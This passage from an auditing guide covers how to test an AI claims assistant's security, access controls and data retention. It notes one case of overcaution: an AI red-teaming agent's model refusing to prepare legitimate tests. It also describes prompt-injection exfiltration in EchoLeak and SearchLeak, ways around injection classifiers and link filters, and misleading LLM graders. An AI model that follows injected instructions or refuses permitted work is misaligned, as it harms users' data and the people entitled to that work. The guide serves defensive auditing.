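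At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. However, a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so the attempts were not independent and another group might have achieved a different rate. Participants also knew more than most real attackers would, since they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. That seems right given how much participants knew, but more skilled attackers could still do better.

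### Results on newer models

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds of the competition up to August 2026. Other recent studies suggest that some newer models resist known attacks much better, but that results depend heavily on the attacker.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) covers attacks on models that produce compliance documents. Attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time on average against Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 55.8% for the older GPT-4o and more than 83% for three small open models. Against Claude Sonnet 5, attempts to extract data succeeded 2% of the time and attacks in three other categories succeeded 0% to 5% of the time, so at least one remaining category must have had a success rate above the average. An insurer worried about data leaks would need the data extraction figure rather than the average.

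*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive tests on seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the adaptive tests, one model writes an attack, another judges the target's response, and the result influences the next attack. On tasks involving tools, the adaptive tests found many failures in every model, while the fixed tests found almost none.

Zhang and colleagues tested a single target, Kimi K2.6, with 49 combinations of attacking and judging model. The measured failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77%, while fixed tests gave between 0% and 5.5%. The choice of attacking model explained about 74% of the variation and the choice of judge about 6%, so a low rate in an audit may reflect a weak attacker. The failures include invented facts and excessive refusals as well as security problems, and the system is designed to return to areas where it has already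 found weaknesses. The researchers therefore warn that the rates do not measure how often failures happen in real use.

Good adaptive attack tools are also hard to obtain. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), almost none can be rerun when a new model comes out, because most researchers withhold their code or attack models for fear of misuse. The one openly available tool that could be rerun rarely succeeded, even against older models. If the insurer's auditor used only that tool, a clean result would be almost no evidence that the model is secure.

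Attackers may also combine methods. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes an attacker who starts as an ordinary user, then poisons a web page, waits for the system to retrieve it and uses the result to gain more access. An audit that tests each attacker profile separately could miss such a combination.

### Errors in detecting a success

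Even a realistic attack reveals nothing if the auditor does not notice that it worked. A person can read every answer from 300 attempts, but for 3,000 the auditor will probably use an automated grader, often another language model, whose errors change the measured rate of successful attacks.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the relationship. A grader correctly flags some share of the real successes, called the true positive rate, and wrongly flags some share of the failures, called the false positive rate:

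measured rate = true positive rate × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose 1% of attacks on the insurer's assistant succeed, and the grader marks 90% of successful attacks and 5% of failed ones as successes. The measured rate is 0.90 × 1% + 0.05 × 99%, or about 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate. If no attack ever succeeded, the measured rate would still be 5%. When successes are rare, even a small false positive rate can produce most of the findings.

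Missed successes are more dangerous for an auditor who finds nothing. If the grader flags none of 300 independent attempts, the upper bound on the attack's success rate is 1% only if the grader catches every real success. The bound rises to about 1.5% if the grader detects 65% of them, and to about 17% if it detects 6%.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated graders with human judgements of 596 answers. Three general language models used as graders detected between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. A classifier built for the task detected 97%, but about one in six of its flags was wrong. Attackers can also mislead graders by adding harmless text around a harmful answer. This changed the general models' verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases, and a single sentence of refusal at the beginning was often enough.

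*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the opposite error. On 6,442 answers checked by people, automated graders substantially overestimated attack success and on average performed only slightly better than chance. Because graders can err in either direction, an auditor cannot apply a standard correction and has to check the grader against human judgements on a sample from the system under test. The sample must include answers the grader did not flag, so that the auditor can find successful attacks it missed.

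The same grader can also make different kinds of error on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. Because its errors differ, it gives an attack success rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other. An insurer choosing between the two on those figures would wrongly conclude that the second is more secure.

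Software can check some results more directly. Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check whether the model had taken the forbidden action, and a language model mainly to judge whether the answer concealed it. The insurer's auditor can plant a marker record, a unique piece of invented data, in an injury file and search every output for it. An exact match is almost certainly a real leak, but the search will miss a paraphrase or a translation. Different methods can also give different results for the same runs. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect attacks, a language model judged 19.6% of the runs to be compromised, while a rule-based check put the figure at 15.4%.

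### An automated assessment of Llama Scout

A test by Dreadnode, a security company, shows why a reported success rate needs checking. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an AI agent that plans and runs attacks from a plain-language description. Dreadnode used it against Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, with 68 goals involving harmful or biased content. The agent used three attack methods and five ways of presenting a request, including leaving it unchanged. In about three hours it ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials, and the company reported a success rate of 85%.

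The 85% success rate corresponds to 573 findings from 674 attacks. But Dheekonda and colleagues classify only 401 attacks as full jailbreaks, which alone would give a success rate of 59.5%. They classify another 20 as partial jailbreaks and the remaining 253 as refusals. If each finding comes from a different attack, at least 152 findings must come from attacks classified as refusals, and they rate the same number of findings as low severity.

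Each attack averaged more than 11 trials, so neither percentage is the chance that a single request succeeds. The 401 full jailbreaks amount to about one for every 19 trials.

The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the results. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automated graders make mistakes and that they did not compare the agent's choices with those of human experts. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* adds that a high rate on a mid-size model from April 2025 is weak evidence about the strongest current models. Dheekonda told the outlet that the agent's underlying model sometimes refuses to prepare legitimate tests because it classifies them as harmful, which could leave gaps in an audit. The goals concerned harmful content, so the results have little bearing on whether a system like the insurer's protects its files. The study does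 show that one person can run hundreds of attacks in an afternoon, but someone still has to check which findings are real.

### Whether the tested system is the one in use

Researchers often remove protections to study a model by itself. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* tested four versions of Gemini with the protections outside the model switched off. Such a test can show how well the model resists attacks, but attacks may succeed less often against the full product. A product can also be less safe than its model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that private data can leak through retrieval even if the underlying model is safe.

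Some testers are making their simulated attacks more realistic. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a three-week public contest in which participants attack AI agents running in the same kind of software used in production.

The surrounding system also affects how many attempts an attacker gets. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the insurer locks an account after ten suspicious requests. An attacker with one account then has about a 10% chance of succeeding, instead of the 63% chance that 100 attempts would give. The auditor must test that the lock works and consider attackers who use several accounts or whose requests do not look suspicious. If the auditor's test account is exempt from the lock, the auditor is testing a different system from the one attackers face.

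### Refusal and enforcement

A simulated attack can fail because the model refused or because the system would have blocked the forbidden action anyway. Only the second shows that the system enforces the control. SC Media describes a common gap in testing where a model declines to use a tool in a forbidden way, but the system's settings would have allowed it.

Suppose the insurer says that its assistant can send claim documents only to approved addresses. The auditor asks it to email a file to a private address, and the model refuses all 300 times. The auditor then bypasses the model and sends the same request straight to the email tool, using the assistant's permissions, an invented file and a test mailbox. The email arrives, which shows that nothing else in the system would have stopped it if the model had agreed to send it. The insurer's claim is therefore false, even though the first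 300 tests found no failure.

SC Media recommends this kind of test, in which the auditor simulates a model that cooperates with the attacker and checks whether the rest of the system blocks the action. The test also avoids much of the statistical problem, because a properly written address check in ordinary software always gives the same result for the same address. The auditor can read the code, try each type of address and look for other routes to the tool, instead of estimating a rate from thousands of conversations.

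Counting refusals is a poor way to measure even the model's behaviour. In *INFUSE*, most attacks failed, but models explicitly refused in at most 1% of runs. In the other failed attacks, the model neither carried out the injected instruction nor openly rejected it. A grader that reads only the conversation may also record a successful attack when the model agrees to email the file but the tool rejects the address, so no document leaves the insurer.

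## Checking access permissions

The insurer promises that the claims assistant shows staff only the files that match their clearance. To keep this promise, the system has to identify who is asking, determine what that person may see, and check these permissions on every route by which text from a file can reach an answer.

*Authentication* establishes who someone is, for example with a password and a code from a phone. *Authorisation* determines what that person may do. NIST defines it as the right or permission of a person or program to access a resource. A motor handler can sign in correctly and still have no authorisation to open an injury file.

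The principle of *least privilege* limits access to the minimum a task requires. NIST's entry for the term applies it to users and to processes acting on their behalf, so it covers an AI assistant that looks up files for a handler.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes how Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, lost its billing records. Tymshare's compiler, a program that prepares other programs to run, had permission to write to its own directory so it could store usage statistics there. The billing file was in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to write debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found it valid and let the compiler overwrite the file.

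Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, and could not specify which one it was using. In security, the term now means a program that someone tricks into using its own authority for them. Hardy adds that the compiler's code was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it and became wrong only when they later gave the compiler permission to write to that directory.

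The insurer's assistant can fail in the same way. Suppose the software firm gives it a service account (an account that belongs to a program instead of a person) with access to every claim file. A motor claims handler asks about a crash, and retrieval finds a doctor's report in the related injury file. The document store checks the service account's permissions and releases the report. The handler could not have opened the file directly but reads the diagnosis in the assistant's answer.

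The software firm can prevent this by having the assistant search with the handler's own permissions, so that the document store doesn't return the injury file. Alternatively, it can keep the service account and limit every search to documents the handler is cleared to see. Using the handler's permissions is safer, because a programmer who later adds a feature might forget to include the limit. But it can be harder to build if the documents are in several systems with separate sign-ins.

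### Why the check must come before the model's input

A permission applies to a file, so it no longer protects a passage that retrieval has copied from the file into the model's input. The model may still reveal the diagnosis in other words, and a filter on its answers can miss the rewording, as the filter on the word "diagnosis" did.

The passage also reaches people other than the handler. The logs record the model's input, so an analyst might read a diagnosis that never appeared in an answer. If the model runs on its provider's servers, the provider also receives the diagnosis.

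SC Media points out that a retrieval system may collect unauthorised documents even when the model would decline to use them. It recommends sending queries that request such documents and confirming that the system blocks the documents before assembling the model's input. The insurer's auditor therefore has to inspect the retrieved passages as well as the answers.

Retrieval can also cause errors if it checks the handler's clearance after ranking the passages. Suppose the search selects the ten most relevant passages and then removes those the handler may not see. If all ten come from injury files, the model receives nothing and may answer that no garage quote has arrived, even though one ranked eleventh. Applying the clearance before ranking avoids this error.

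### Eight hundred checks

To test the promise systematically, the auditor creates ten marker records for each of four kinds of claim file, and a test account for each of five roles. Each marker record contains an invented business name and an unusual sum of money, which are likely to survive a paraphrase or a translation. The insurer then states which roles should have access to which files.

| Role | Motor files | Injury files | Property files | Fraud files |
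|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor handler | allow | deny | deny | deny |
| Injury handler | deny | allow | deny | deny |
| Property handler | deny | deny | allow | deny |
| Fraud investigator | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| Log analyst | deny | deny | deny | deny |

The auditor tries to reach every record from every account by four routes:

- a direct question about the record;
- a request to summarise a group of claims that includes it;
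- a search that returns titles and short extracts;
- a tool call, in which the assistant fetches the record through other software, such as the payment system.

This gives 5 × 40 × 4 = 800 checks. The assistant should allow access in 280 of them and deny it in 520. The auditor needs to test all four routes because programmers may have built them separately. For example, the search page might check clearances while the summary feature reads from an index that contains every file. If each check takes ten seconds, a script can finish all 800 in a little over two hours.

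An "allow" check passes if the marker appears in the answer. A "deny" check passes only if the marker is missing from both the answer and the model's input, since a refusal by the model does not show that the system enforces the permission.

A marker may also be missing because the search failed to find it. The fraud investigator's account, which should have access to all 40 records, helps rule this out. If the investigator asks the same question and gets the marker, the question works, and a motor handler's failure to get it is evidence that the control held. If the investigator gets nothing either, the auditor has to rewrite the question and run the check again.

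### How to read a wrong "allow"

Suppose 799 of 800 checks give the right result, but in the other one the motor handler gets a summary containing a marker from an injury file. The control has failed despite a score of 99.9%. The correct results help the auditor locate the fault. If more checks had failed, the pattern of failures would suggest different causes.

| Pattern of wrong "allow" results | Likely cause |
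|---|---|
| One injury file leaks by every route | The file has the wrong label or permissions |
| All ten injury files leak, but only in summaries | The summary feature skips the permission check |
| All ten leak by every route, but only to motor handlers | The motor handler's role or account has too many rights |
| All ten leak by every route to every role | The assistant uses a broad service account and nothing checks the user |

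The auditor then compares the result with the permissions in the document store. If the store denies motor handlers access to the file but the assistant discloses it, the assistant has failed to enforce the permission, and the software firm has to repair the assistant. If the store gives motor handlers access, the assistant has correctly enforced a permission that was too broad, and the insurer has to change it.

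For example, an employee may have shared a folder of medical reports with the whole company five years ago. Few people noticed, because a handler had to know where to look. The assistant searches everything the handler has permission to open, so an ordinary question can now bring up one of the reports. Blocking the assistant from the folder would hide the problem, but any employee could still open the folder directly.

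The expected results must therefore come from the insurer's decision about what each role needs. An auditor who copied them from the document store's current settings would mark the shared folder "allow" for everyone, and the assistant would pass.

### Why a wrong "deny" matters

A wrong "deny" exposes no data but can harm a customer. If the assistant cannot find a doctor's report that an injury handler is entitled to see, it may say that none has arrived, and the handler may delay or reject the claim. An assistant whose search is broken would pass all 520 "deny" checks and fail all 280 "allow" checks, so a report that counted only leaks would make it look perfectly secure.

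The wording of a refusal can also disclose information. If a motor claims handler asks about a claim and the assistant replies that they may not open its fraud file, they learn that the insurer is investigating the customer. The parties should decide before testing whether revealing that a fraud file exists counts as a failure. If it does, the assistant has to give the same answer whether or not one exists.

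### How long a revoked permission keeps working

When a handler moves from injury claims to motor claims, an administrator revokes the old permission, but the assistant may not apply the change immediately. It may use a copy of the permissions that it updates every hour, or it may have checked the handler's rights only at sign-in. An open conversation may still contain passages from injury files.

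To measure the delay, the auditor signs in with a test account that has permission to read a marker record and confirms that the assistant discloses it. The administrator then revokes the permission and notes the time. The auditor repeats the request every minute by each of the four routes, both in the open conversation and in a new one. The delay ends at some point between the last allowed request and the first denied one. The auditor keeps testing for a while after the first denial, because a system that runs on several servers may deny one request and allow the next.

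A revocation can take effect at very different times across the routes. In an illustrative test, the administrator revokes the permission at 10:00. The assistant refuses direct questions about the record from 10:06 but includes the record in summaries until 10:52. In the conversation that was already open, it discloses the record until the handler signs out at 17:30. The auditor should report all three times, since a single average would hide the longest delay.

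One test may also understate the longest possible delay. If the assistant updates its permissions every 60 minutes and the administrator revokes one at a random moment, the delay is equally likely to be anything from zero to 60 minutes, with an expected value of 30. The expected longest delay over *n* independent tests is 60 × *n*/(*n* + 1) minutes, or 50 minutes for five tests. An auditor who knows the schedule can observe a delay of nearly 60 minutes in one test by having the administrator revoke the permission just after an update.

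The parties must also agree on when the delay begins. A test that starts when the administrator updates the permissions measures only the software's delay. It leaves out the days a handler keeps the old rights before the Friday update.

### Tools and write access

An agent that can change records or send messages needs more checks than an assistant that only reads. Least privilege is also harder to apply to such an agent, because nobody knows in advance exactly which steps it will take. NIST began to address this in a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the draft proposes treating agents as identifiable entities. Otherwise they could gain extensive rights across an organisation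 without anyone clearly accountable for their actions. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, a law firm's guide to the consultation, invites developers to describe least-privilege controls for agents that behave unpredictably.

For each tool, the auditor lists the actions that each role may take. A motor claims handler might be allowed to look up a payment but not to change the bank account that receives it. The auditor tries both actions through the assistant, then by calling the tool directly with the assistant's permissions. The auditor should run these tests on a copy of the system. Afterwards the auditor checks the payment record, because the model's output may report a change that was not made or omit one that was.

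STIG Viewer's *Least Privilege*, which reproduces the text of a NIST control, says organisations consider creating additional accounts where least privilege requires them. The insurer could give the assistant one account for reading claims and another for changing payments, and make the second available only after a supervisor approves a change. The auditor would then try to change a payment with the reading account and without the supervisor's approval.

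Agents often prove their authorisation with tokens, pieces of data that software presents when it requests access. The auditor checks whose rights a token carries, which tools accept it and when it expires. A token should not appear in the model's input or in the logs, where an attacker might obtain it and use it without going through the agent.

Narrow tokens can also limit the damage from a confused deputy. Hardy's solution was a *capability*, which both identifies a particular file and authorises a program to use it. If the assistant processes a garage quote with a token that covers only the related claim, hidden instructions in the quote cannot make it open other customers' files, though they could still make it misuse data from that claim.

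### Separation between customers and control of the instructions

If the software firm sells the same assistant to several insurers, the auditor also has to test whether one insurer can reach another's records. The auditor sets up two test companies, puts different marker records in each and tries to reach each company's records from the other's accounts. They also send requests directly to the software with the company identifier changed, because the assistant's screens may never offer that option.

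The standing instructions need their own access check, since anyone who can edit them can change how the assistant behaves for every user. The auditor lists who may read, edit and approve the instructions, then tries to edit a test copy from each role that isn't allowed to. The list should include accounts used by programs, because one that only needs to store search queries may also be able to overwrite the instructions.

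### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending an employee an email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains that the email contained instructions for the model. When the employee later asked a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents. It then followed the instructions and put confidential data into the web address of an image. The employee's browser requested the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker.

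Microsoft had several controls against such an attack. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions but missed the email, which read like a message to a person. A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers but did not recognise every way of writing them. A browser rule limited which sites images could load from, but a permitted Microsoft service would fetch an outside address on request.

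The file permissions worked as intended, since Copilot needed only documents that the employee could open. Copilot acted as a confused deputy, using the employee's authority on behalf of the email's sender, so the 800 checks would have missed EchoLeak. To find it, an auditor could put a marker record in a test employee's files, send that employee an email containing a test instruction, and ask Copilot several ordinary questions. The control fails if any outgoing request contains the marker, even if the answer on the screen looks normal.

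*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) recommends separating outside emails from internal documents in the model's input. It suggests, among other things, labelling outside text and telling the model never to follow commands in it. This works only if the model obeys, and Nasr and colleagues broke comparable defences with adaptive attacks. Excluding outside emails from any request that uses internal documents would not rely on the model, but its answers would miss relevant messages. Commenting on Aim's findings, Willison (2025) attributes such attacks to a combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. An auditor can start by listing the features that combine all three.

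Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, and Aim disclosed it in June. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers, and administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack. A customer's auditor could have discovered the leak but would have needed Microsoft to fix it.

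### SearchLeak

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a related attack on Copilot's enterprise search, in which the employee had to click one link. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address but carried a search query that Copilot treated as instructions. Copilot searched the employee's mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image.

Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any code in an answer into harmless text, but it acted only after Copilot had finished writing. By then the browser, which displayed the answer as it arrived, had already requested the image. The rule on permitted sites failed too, because it allowed requests to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, whose servers then contacted the attacker's address. EchoLeak had also used a permitted Microsoft service to pass data to an outsider.

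An auditor could have found the fault by using a test account to open a link containing a prepared query, and recording all network traffic from the moment Copilot began to answer. An auditor who examined only the finished answer would have missed it. The auditor could also have checked whether any site on the permitted list would fetch an outside address, which is why Varonis recommends reviewing the list.

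As in EchoLeak, Copilot had the employee's permissions, so the attacker effectively gained that employee's access without signing in. The possible damage depended on how much the employee could open. If a company had given all its staff access to salary files, an attacker could have reached those files through any employee, even though Copilot enforced the permissions correctly.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) classifies the flaw as critical but gives it a base score of 6.5 out of 10, which is "medium" on the standard scale. The score reflects that the attack required a click and could disclose data but not change it. Microsoft reported no exploitation and had fixed the flaw by the time it published the notice in June 2026.

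### McKinsey's Lilli assistant

The consulting firm McKinsey built Lilli, an AI assistant, for its staff of more than 40,000. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, by the security start-up CodeWall, reports that the start-up's AI agent gained full read and write access to Lilli's production database within two hours on 28 February 2026. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which software accepts requests. Most required users to sign in, but 22 did not. One of these had a flaw that let outsiders send their own commands to the database.

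CodeWall says the database held 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts and records of 728,000 files. It also contained Lilli's standing instructions, which an attacker could have rewritten, though CodeWall does not claim to have done so. If its account is right, the system failed to authenticate users and also violated the principle of least privilege, because an endpoint that stored search queries did not need permission to edit the instructions.

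McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms a vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. McKinsey investigated with help from an outside forensics firm and found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the files themselves were stored separately and were "never at risk" (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*).

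Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, finds the vulnerability credible but its claimed extent unproven. He distinguishes between data an attacker could have reached, data someone accessed, and data someone verifiably took. CodeWall's large figures may be counts of what was in the database, while McKinsey's statement concerns access to client information, so both could be true. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, and its post advertises its testing service. CodeWall also claims that a change to the instructions would leave no trace in the logs, which Kiledjian rejects as too absolute.

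CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. He said CodeWall regarded McKinsey's disclosure policy as explicit authorisation to test. Kiledjian replies that such a policy does not give blanket permission to explore a production database, and that nobody has confirmed McKinsey's policy covered Lilli.

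An auditor could have found the missing authentication simply by sending a request to every documented endpoint without signing in and listing those that responded. To test least privilege, the auditor could have tried to edit a test instruction with the database account used to store search queries. The 800 checks on the insurer's assistant would have missed both faults, because they use only signed-in accounts and go through the assistant. Adding a person with no account as a sixth role, and direct requests to the underlying software as a fifth route, would raise the total to 6 × 40 × 5 = 1,200.

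## Checking how long data is kept

The insurer also promises to delete prompts after 30 days. Testing this takes at least a month, and some copies may be on computers that neither the insurer nor the auditor can search.

### Retention, deletion and legal hold

*Retention* is how long an organisation keeps any copy of data. *Deletion* means that nobody can recover the data. Software often hides data well before deleting it. When a ChatGPT user deletes a chat, it disappears from their account immediately, but OpenAI normally takes up to 30 days to delete it permanently, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025).

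A *legal hold* is a duty to keep data that may become evidence in a court case. It overrides the normal deletion schedule, and the people whose data it covers may never hear of it.

Under *zero data retention*, a model provider doesn't store a customer's prompts or the model's answers after returning each answer. Providers grant it on request, usually to businesses and with exclusions.

### What zero data retention leaves out

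The table compares the main exclusions in OpenAI's late-2026 terms with those in Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Both sets of terms concern the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses a model.

| Exclusion | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Features that need storage | Keeps uploaded files, saved conversations and batch jobs until the customer deletes them | Keeps files until the customer deletes them or they expire, batch jobs for 29 days and code-execution data for up to 30 |
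| Suspicious content | Keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material | May keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years |
| Certain models | May exclude a model for a particular customer, with written notice | Requires 30 days' retention for its Fable and Mythos models, with some exceptions |
| Cached data | May keep it for up to 24 hours | Keeps it in memory until the cache expires |
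| Outside services | Their own retention policies apply | Their own retention policies apply |

Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which are programs that label text as harmful or harmless.

An auditor can easily mistake a partial zero data retention arrangement for a complete one. Anthropic generally doesn't block requests that use a feature excluded from the arrangement, so a successful request may still leave a stored copy. Anthropic also enables the arrangement separately for each organisation, and a new organisation under the same account starts without it. OpenAI lets administrators turn the arrangement off for a single project. The insurer's auditor therefore has to check the exact project the assistant uses and every feature it calls.

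Switching models can also change how long data is kept. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required limited data retention for its most capable models, even for customers who already had zero data retention.

"Zero" also refers only to what the provider keeps. A newer Anthropic arrangement puts data for safety checks in the customer's own storage, and a comparable OpenAI arrangement requires customers to set up their own storage. If the insurer chose either one, its 30-day promise would have to cover that storage.

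### The copies one prompt can leave

Copies of a prompt to the claims assistant can remain in at least seven places. The table is based on a typical design, so the auditor would have to confirm each row with the companies involved.

| Copy | Who holds it | Why it exists | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat history | Software firm | Handlers reopen old conversations | The nightly deletion program |
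| Application log | Software firm | Engineers trace faults, and analysts read a version without names | The log's own expiry setting |
| Abuse-monitoring store | Model provider | The provider looks for misuse | The provider's schedule |
| Cache | Model provider | Repeated text takes less computing time | Expiry, often within a day |
| Search index | Insurer | Staff search past conversations | Deletion of the entry or a rebuild of the index |
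| Backup | Cloud platform | The insurer can recover from a failure | Expiry of the whole backup |
| Training or test set | Software firm | Developers improve the assistant or check a new version | A person who remembers that the copy exists |

These copies expire at different times. By default, OpenAI's Responses API stores each response for at least 30 days. The insurer promised a maximum of 30 days, so this default would leave it no margin.

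Retention periods can also add up. When a customer deletes content from a search index that OpenAI hosts, OpenAI removes it 30 days later. If the insurer kept past prompts in such an index and its program deleted them on day 30, OpenAI could still have copies until day 60.

A model trained on a prompt may still hold memorised parts of it after the software firm deletes the prompt from the training set.

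### A marker test for deletion

The auditor can test the promise by planting marker records. At 10:00 on 1 March, the auditor signs in as a motor handler and asks about an invented claim. The prompt contains one marker and the claim file contains another, because the promise also covers passages that retrieval adds to the prompt. The claim file may stay in the document store, so finding the second marker there is not a failure.

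Each marker needs an invented name, a random number and an odd but harmless phrase, such as "a green canoe in the garage". The software that prepares logs for the analysts removes names and may remove numbers, but it will probably leave the phrase.

On day 1, the auditor searches every store for the markers and lists where they appear. This first search also tests the search method. If a log should contain the prompt but the auditor can't find it, the log may be encrypted or compressed, and another empty result on day 31 wouldn't show that the prompt had been deleted.

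The 30 days end at 10:00 on 31 March. On 1 April, which is day 31, the auditor searches every store again, including those where nothing appeared on day 1. An illustrative result might look like this:

| Store | Day 1 | Day 31 | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat history | found | not found | Deletion worked |
| Application log | found | not found | Deletion worked |
| Analysts' version of the log | found | found | The deletion program doesn't cover it |
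| Backup | found | found | The platform keeps backups for 90 days |
| Test set | not found | found | A developer copied the prompt on day 12 |
| Provider's stores | no access | no access | Unknown |

The control has failed in three places, and an auditor who searched only the chat history would have passed it. Searching only the places on the day 1 list would have missed the test set.

The auditor then asks the insurer to delete the remaining copies and searches again after the deadline for such requests. To test deletion on request properly, the auditor also sends a second marked prompt at the start of the test and deletes it with the assistant's delete button a day later. Scheduled deletion and the delete button may use different code, so one can work while the other fails.

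The auditor also tests backups by having an administrator restore an old one to an isolated copy of the system, then checking whether prompts that the insurer had deleted reappear. If they do, the insurer must repeat those deletions whenever it restores a backup.

A single marker shows only what happened to one prompt. To judge operating effectiveness over six months, the auditor could plant a marker every week and search for each one 31 days later. If an expired password stopped the deletion program for six weeks, the auditor would find about six markers that should have been deleted.

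### Why an outsider cannot prove that no copy exists

Suppose two providers run the same model with the same settings, and one secretly saves every prompt to an extra disk. Both return the same answers, so no series of questions can reveal which one saves the prompts. Asking the model whether it remembers a prompt doesn't help either, because the model normally can't read the provider's logs.

An insider with full access can do better but still can't prove that no copy exists, because the search covers only the stores that someone has listed. An engineer may have saved a prompt in a spreadsheet that isn't on the list. A search that finds nothing supports the promise only for the places the auditor searched.

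The auditor therefore has to combine several kinds of evidence, listed here from strongest to weakest:

1. **Direct search.** The auditor looks for a marker in the stores themselves, using a method that found it earlier.
2. **Deletion log.** The program's records list what it deleted and when. An auditor can compare the number of prompts that handlers sent on a given day with the number the program later deleted. However, a program that misses a store also produces no record of that store.
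3. **Settings.** A 30-day expiry setting is evidence of what the software should do now. It doesn't prove that the software does it, or that the setting was the same last month.
4. **Independent attestation.** An outside firm examines the provider and reports its conclusions. The insurer needs to know which stores the firm examined, over which months and by which tests.
5. **Contract promise.** The provider agrees to delete the data. The insurer can sue if the provider breaks the agreement, but first it has to find out.

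The order isn't strict, since an attestation based on six months of direct searches is better evidence than a screenshot of a setting. For the model provider's stores, the insurer may have only its own account settings, an attestation and a contract. If so, the audit report should describe that part of the promise as unverified by direct search.

### What outsiders have measured

Outsiders have measured one property related to retention, whether a provider shares its prompt cache between customers. When a language model processes a prompt, it produces intermediate results that the provider can cache and reuse for later prompts that begin with the same text. This reuse makes the first word of the answer arrive sooner. If customers share a cache, one customer can infer from an unusually fast response that another recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

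Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, turned this into a statistical test. They used two accounts, a "victim" and an "attacker", and prompts made of 5,000 random letters that nobody else was likely to have sent. In half of the measurements, the victim sent a prompt, the attacker sent another with the same first 95%, and the researchers timed the response to the attacker. In the other half, the attacker sent a completely new prompt. The researchers limited each answer to one token (a word or part of a word) so that they measured the time to process the prompt, not to write a long answer.

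If the provider has no shared cache, the two sets of response times should follow the same distribution. This is the null hypothesis. The researchers tested it with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

*D* = max over *t* of [*F*(*t*) − *G*(*t*)]

*F*(*t*) is the share of responses that arrived within time *t* when the attacker reused the victim's text, and *G*(*t*) is the same share for new text. For example, if 60% of the responses to reused text and 25% of the responses to new text arrived within 0.2 seconds, the gap between *F*(0.2) and *G*(0.2) would be 35 percentage points.

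Gu and colleagues took 250 timings of each kind and set the significance level at 10⁻⁸ to make false alarms very rare. With that many timings, *D* has to reach about 27 percentage points to be significant. They tested first with a single account, then with two accounts in the same organisation, and then with two in different organisations. A detection at the last stage meant that unrelated customers shared a cache.

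In September and October 2024, the researchers tested 17 providers. They detected caching at eight, and caches shared between unrelated customers at seven of them: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. OpenAI shared the cache of an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for search, between customers, but only shared the cache of its chat model, GPT-4o mini, within each organisation. Anthropic, the eighth provider, set the same limit for Claude 3 Haiku. Both findings matched the companies' documentation, which supports the accuracy of the test.

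A negative result doesn't prove that a provider has no cache, though. DeepSeek documented a cache and reported cache hits in its responses, but the researchers found no difference in timing.

An attacker would also need a good guess at the victim's text. Gu and colleagues could not extract unknown prompts word by word, partly because sending a guess can put that guess into the cache and spoil the next measurement. They thought extraction might be easier for forms where only a few private details are unknown, and an insurer's prompts may be much like that.

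The researchers reported their findings to the providers in October 2024. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation, and OpenAI fixed the embedding model. These results are two years old, so an auditor should repeat the test, which cost less than $10 per run for the chat models. If the software firm serves several insurers through one account with the model provider, the auditor should also test between insurers, because they would all share a cache limited to one organisation.

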